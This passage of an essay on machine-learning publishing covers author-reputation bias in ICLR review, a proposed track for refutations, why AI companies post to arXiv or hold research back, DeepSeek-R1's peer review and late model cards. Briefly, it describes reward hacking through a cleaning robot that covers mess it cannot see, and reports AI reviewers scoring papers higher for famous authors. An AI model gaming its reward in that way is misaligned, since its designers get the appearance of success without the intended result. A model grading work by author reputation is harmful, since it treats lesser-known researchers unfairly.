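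The method works only if posting early does not itself bring citations. If it does, the second bracket is too large, and subtracting it hides some of the effect on acceptance. Feldman's 65 per cent is a reason to worry about this, although it was only a correlation. Elazar and colleagues knew of no study that had demonstrated a flag-planting effect and doubted that one was common enough to distort their results, but they conceded that nobody could test the assumption with their data. They called for an experiment that would randomly assign authors to post early or to wait.

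Two larger studies from 2026 give more reason to suspect bias, especially in close decisions. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 with scores near the acceptance threshold, where the area chair has the most discretion. Among papers with equal scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution were slightly less likely to be accepted. The gap was 3.4 percentage points when a preprint had made the authors identifiable before the decision, and 0.2 points when none had.

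That contrast is what one would expect if famous institutions influenced area chairs, but it does not prove that they did. Researchers choose whether to post preprints, and an area chair may not have seen a paper's preprint. The overall gap for 2019 to 2025 also failed one of the authors' stricter statistical tests, though a 2.8-point gap among ICLR's 2026 submissions passed it.

Ibrahim and colleagues then checked whether area chairs had held authors from less prestigious institutions to a higher standard. If so, these authors' accepted papers should have been better than others with the same scores, but they received fewer citations. This is only weak evidence against a higher standard, because papers from famous institutions can attract more citations than equally good papers from elsewhere. Area chairs may also have treated the institution as a clue to quality, which double-blind review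 is supposed to prevent even when the clue is accurate.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, studied review scores instead of final decisions. Among more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, ratings rose with the reputation of the authors' institutions, and rose faster for papers already on arXiv when review began. For those papers, the rating gap between the least and most reputable institutions was wider by at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This difference was largest among borderline papers, and was not statistically significant when the researchers considered only the first author's institution. They regard their estimate as an upper bound, because authors who post early tend to come from more reputable institutions.

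Zhao and colleagues also had five AI models rate 600 of the submissions, varying only the description of the author. Four of the models gave the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points more when the author was described as a famous senior researcher than when the author was described as little known. This isolates the effect of reputation on AI reviewers, but human reviewers may react differently.

### Is the bias small enough to ignore?

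Mishkin and colleagues argue that any bias from knowing who wrote a paper is tiny compared with the randomness of review. From the studies available in 2020, they concluded that this knowledge changed a paper's chance of acceptance by at most three or four percentage points, or perhaps five. They compared this with an experiment at NIPS 2014 in which two committees judged the same submissions, and put the randomness of the process at around 50 per cent. They saw no sense in giving up the benefits of arXiv to remove a bias about a tenth as large as that randomness.

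However, one of these numbers is a change in the chance of acceptance, while the other is how often committees disagree. At 3.4 points per paper, an author outside the top institutions would lose about one acceptance for every 30 borderline submissions. That loss is modest, but noise in the process doesn't make it any fairer, because luck tends to even out over many submissions while a bias keeps hurting the same people.

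Their comparison of risks is more convincing. They read one study of ICLR as showing that posting early might lower an unknown author's chance of acceptance by about three percentage points. But ICLR was rejecting 75 to 80 per cent of submissions at the time, and an author who waited and was rejected would have nothing public to show for the work and no dated record if somebody else published the idea. That looks like the greater risk for most beginners.

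### A proposed conference track for refutations

Critics of a published paper have few good places to raise their objections. In a position paper, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the largest machine learning conferences have no official way to attach corrections to papers and cannot force authors to withdraw them. They mention Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, whose paper has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

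Formal critiques often go unnoticed as well. The online journal *Distill* published a response to a well-known paper on adversarial examples that has received about 2 per cent as many citations as the original. ICLR allows public comments on OpenReview, but Schaeffer and colleagues say these have little influence. In one case they describe, a comment alleged that a 2025 submission had suppressed contrary evidence. The area chair rejected the paper but was overruled, and ICLR selected it for special attention as a "spotlight".

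Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, starting with a pilot. Researchers would submit criticism of earlier work, including their own, and reviewers would assess it as they do other papers. The criticised authors would take part in the review, and an accepted critique would carry the same prestige as an ordinary conference paper. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that their case relies partly on anecdotes and that others would probably give a different account of several of their examples. Some of them also wrote critiques that the paper cites, so they have an interest in seeing such work rewarded.

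A track like this would give people a reason to spend months checking an influential result, which a reviewer with a few weeks and several other papers cannot do. But a critique published this way would take longer to appear than a blog post, and the flawed paper could collect many citations in the meantime. The track is also meant mainly for research that conferences have already published. Goldberg criticized a preprint, and anyone who finds a serious error in a paper that exists only on arXiv would probably still have to post the criticism online and hope that people read it.

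## Why do company laboratories post results straight to arXiv, and when do they hold back?

In physics, where arXiv began, authors posted papers that they had also sent to a journal. Dietterich told AIhub that computer science had moved away from this practice by 2020. People at companies and laboratories were posting many papers that, as far as he could tell, they had not submitted anywhere else. He guessed that they were using arXiv as "a form of rapid publication".

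A company can skip peer review more easily than a student, who may need an accepted paper to get a job. People will read a Google paper because it comes from Google. Company researchers still have careers to think about, though, and many of their papers also go to conferences. Of four well-known papers that company researchers posted between 2013 and 2017, three later appeared at a major conference or in a journal, and the fourth, a list of research problems in AI safety, stayed only on arXiv.

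### Recruiting researchers

Of their reasons for publishing, companies have spoken most openly about recruitment. In late 2016, LeCun explained how Facebook's AI laboratory, FAIR, attracted talented people, saying that publishing there was "not just a possibility, it's a requirement" (Shead, *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds*). He argued that scientists build their careers on intellectual impact, so a company that forbids them to discuss their work will "basically ruin their career".

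LeCun was contrasting Facebook with companies like Apple, whose researchers could attend conferences but gave no talks about their work and named their employer only when asked. He was competing with those companies for researchers, so the comparison served his interests. Secrecy had also not stopped Apple from hiring Russ Salakhutdinov, a leading researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, in October 2016. But on 5 December Salakhutdinov made much the same case as LeCun, announcing at NIPS that Apple would start publishing to attract and keep researchers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016).

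Apple's first AI paper appeared on arXiv later that month. It described a way to train image-recognition systems on computer-generated pictures, which are cheap because they come already labeled but look artificial. One network makes the pictures more realistic while a second is trained to tell them from real photographs. Apple's researchers used the improved pictures to train systems that estimate where a person is looking or how a hand is positioned.

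Apple's researchers had submitted the paper for review on 15 November (Reisinger, 2016, *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*), three weeks before Salakhutdinov's announcement. The computer vision conference CVPR published it the following year as Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2017), *Learning From Simulated and Unsupervised Images Through Adversarial Training*. Apple was therefore not avoiding peer review. Posting on arXiv let it show recruits within weeks, before the conference, that it meant what it had said.

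LeCun and Salakhutdinov were defending publication in general. Their argument explains why a company publishes at all better than why it posts to arXiv first, because a conference paper also gives a researcher something to show.

### Getting other people to use the work

A company may also want outsiders to work on problems it will eventually face itself. Google said so fairly directly about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote together. The paper describes five ways a machine learning system might cause accidents. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For instance, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess with something it cannot see through.

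Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that earlier discussion of AI risks had been mostly hypothetical, and called for "rigorous, open, cross-institution work" on systems that behave as intended. A free paper that anyone could read and cite suited that purpose.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, has two versions on arXiv, from June and July 2016, and its record there lists no journal or conference reference. Google's own list of publications also describes it only as an arXiv preprint. It still became a standard reference in AI safety. It might have been an awkward fit for a conference, since it reviewed earlier work and proposed research directions, while most conference papers present new results. arXiv might also reject it today, because a moderator could reasonably class it as a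 survey or position paper, and computer scientists must now get those through peer review first.

DeepMind's Atari paper gave other researchers a method to build on. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) posted *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* on 19 December 2013, when DeepMind was an independent London start-up. Google bought the company the following year. The paper described a program that learned to play video games by trial and error, using only the screen images and changes in the score. The program's network took the last four sampled frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and estimated how many points each joystick move would eventually bring.

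Successive frames of a game are very similar, which makes learning from them in order inefficient and sometimes unstable. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the most recent million frames and trained the network on random samples from this memory. Using the same network and settings for every game, the program beat all earlier methods at six of seven games and a human expert at three.

DeepMind also presented the paper at a NIPS workshop, a small meeting with lighter review than the main conference. In February 2015, *Nature* published a fuller study covering 49 games. Other researchers could therefore work with the method for 14 months before the journal version appeared.

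### Choosing the date

Companies race each other to publish, as universities do, and a dated arXiv posting can support a claim to have been first. Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, gave AIhub the image-captioning papers as an example of flag-planting. He remembered all the big laboratories posting them within a week of each other, though the dates run from October to December 2014. He also said that moderators ask authors to finish papers that look incomplete. The companies may have seen their own motives differently.

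Posting to arXiv also lets a company decide when the public first sees a result, instead of fitting its publicity around a conference committee's calendar. arXiv received *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the morning of Tuesday 21 June 2016, US Eastern time, and on its usual timetable would have made the paper public that evening. The next day, Olah's blog post said that Google was publishing the paper "today".

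Google researchers posted the most influential of these papers, *Attention Is All You Need*, on 12 June 2017, about six months before the NIPS conference in December. The paper introduced the Transformer, a network design that relates the words in a text to one another directly instead of processing them one at a time. Google tested it mainly on translation, but it later became the basis of most large language models, including OpenAI's GPT series.

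The arXiv record for "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) has seven versions: four from June 2017, one from 6 December, in the week of the NIPS conference, and two from the summer of 2023. The abstract in the NIPS catalogue reports different results from the current one on arXiv. The NIPS abstract gives a score of 27.5 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a scale that compares machine translations with human ones, and an improvement of more than one point over the previous best. The arXiv abstract gives 28.4 and an improvement of more than two points. The conference catalogue may have kept an abstract from the original submission. Readers can open the earlier versions on arXiv to see when the figure changed.

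### Reports that leave out the method

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, on its own website rather than on arXiv. It at first withheld the largest version of the model, citing the risk of misuse. Researchers still cited the paper widely. A company that can count on press coverage doesn't need arXiv's daily announcement to find readers, though an unknown student might.

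OpenAI posted its technical report on GPT-4 to arXiv in March 2023. The report gave the model's scores on many examinations and benchmarks and discussed its risks, but left out its size, its design, the data and computing power used in training, and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving these out.

In the Atari paper, by contrast, Mnih and colleagues gave the number and size of the filters in each layer of their network, set out the learning procedure line by line, and stated that they had trained on 10 million frames. A capable student could try to rebuild the program from that description, whereas OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out too much for anyone to rebuild the model, however much money they had. Outsiders could test the finished model through OpenAI's service, but they could not work out which training choices had produced the results.

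arXiv accepted both documents, since its moderators do not check whether a paper contains enough detail for others to replicate the work. Posting there fixed the date and text of OpenAI's claims without making them any easier to verify.

### Stricter approval at Google DeepMind and Meta

Publishing the Transformer paper also helped Google's competitors, who built successful products on it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company wanted to protect its lead.

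*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises a report that DeepMind researchers now needed several approvals before publishing and that some papers had to wait six months. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* says the delay applied to work the company considered strategic. One current researcher told the *Financial Times* that it was hard to picture Google releasing the Transformer paper to everyone today.

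A six-month embargo keeps a paper from readers altogether. Peer review can take at least as long, but authors can post a preprint while they wait for a conference's decision. An embargo also leaves researchers without a public date to show they had an idea first if a rival posts the same one.

Researchers also said that the company held back work showing Google's own models performing poorly and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Withholding such results is more troubling than delaying a new training method, which mainly slows other researchers down. If a company publishes only its successes, readers will think its models are better than they are, and they cannot correct for papers they do not know exist.

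DeepMind responded that it still shares hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google's DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*. That may well be true, but a laboratory could publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that matter most to its rivals or embarrass it. The allegations, though, came largely from unnamed people, some of whom had left the company, so it is hard to judge how often DeepMind blocked a paper.

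Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules marked "the end of an era of openness". She doubted that DeepMind would release anything like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily under them. This may be too pessimistic, because AlphaFold is clearly valuable to biologists but reveals little about how to build a better chatbot, so it might not count as strategic.

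Meta has moved in the same direction, though LeCun once described publishing at FAIR as compulsory. The Decoder, citing a report in The Information, wrote in *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* that by autumn 2025 FAIR's projects needed stricter internal review before release, and that some employees felt this limited their scientific freedom. LeCun considered stepping down that September, partly over Meta's choice of chief scientist for its new superintelligence laboratories and, in one reading of the report, partly over the new rules.

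LeCun's recruitment argument still applies, because researchers want people to see their work and a company that stops them from publishing may lose some of them. But most of the research Facebook was publishing in 2016 was not closely tied to its products. Once the research itself became the product, a paper that attracted a new employee could also help a competitor.

### What peer review added to DeepSeek-R1

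In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek posted a report to arXiv on R1, one of its main models, and later took the report through peer review. R1 is a language model that works through problems in steps before answering. DeepSeek trained it largely by rewarding correct answers, without showing it human examples of how to reason, and let anyone download it.

*Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper on 17 September. R1 was thought to be the first major large language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human, clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used, and added information about safety.

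According to the new supplementary material, training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for its base model. Reviewers also raised the suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which would have contained AI-generated text.

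Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely certain of that answer, but he found it plausible because other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's method and it seemed to work well without OpenAI's data. This evidence came from people who had used the preprint, and the reviewers could not have produced it themselves in a few weeks.

Review left some questions open. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, and another reviewer said in Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that it was too early to draw conclusions about how the company's models work internally. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by an AI governance researcher, questioned both the review and DeepSeek's claims about novelty and cost, and argued that companies should be required to document their data in a standard form.

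The journal version also came too late to affect how most people first used the work, since users had already downloaded R1 10.9 million times. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought almost all research that year on training language models by trial and error might have drawn on it in some way. Review did give later readers a clearer account, and DeepSeek had to answer reviewers' questions on the record. A company that only posts on arXiv can ignore such questions.

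### arXiv or the company's own website

Most companies publish the main report on a new model outside journals. It may be a technical report, which describes the model and its performance, or a system card or model card, which usually concentrates on tests and risks. By 2025, companies differed in where they posted these documents. Anthropic put the system cards for its Claude models on its own website. OpenAI did the same but later posted some of its cards, including GPT-4o's, to arXiv. Google itself published a card for Gemini 2.5, then posted a longer report to arXiv in July 2025. Meta had posted its Llama 3 report to arXiv in 2024, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, regularly posted theirs there.

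The choice between arXiv and a company's own website matters most when somebody later disputes what the company knew or claimed. arXiv keeps old versions, so a reader can check whether a safety result or a benchmark score has changed. A company can replace or remove a file on its own website without telling anyone. A careful company will list its changes, but if it doesn't, readers can only find them if somebody else saved a copy.

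Neither choice subjects the report to peer review. A critic can do more with a downloadable model and a vague report than with a detailed report on a model that outsiders can't examine. Many Chinese laboratories have released both the report and the model, so outsiders can run their own tests. With a closed model, outsiders have to rely more on what the company discloses.

Companies have also published these documents late. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not appeared. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the public could first use the model, and British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking its promises (Fortune, August 2025).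 At an international summit in 2024, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies had helped test them.

Posting the card on arXiv would have given it a reliable date but would not have made Google publish it any sooner. People who used the model in those first three weeks did not have the card.
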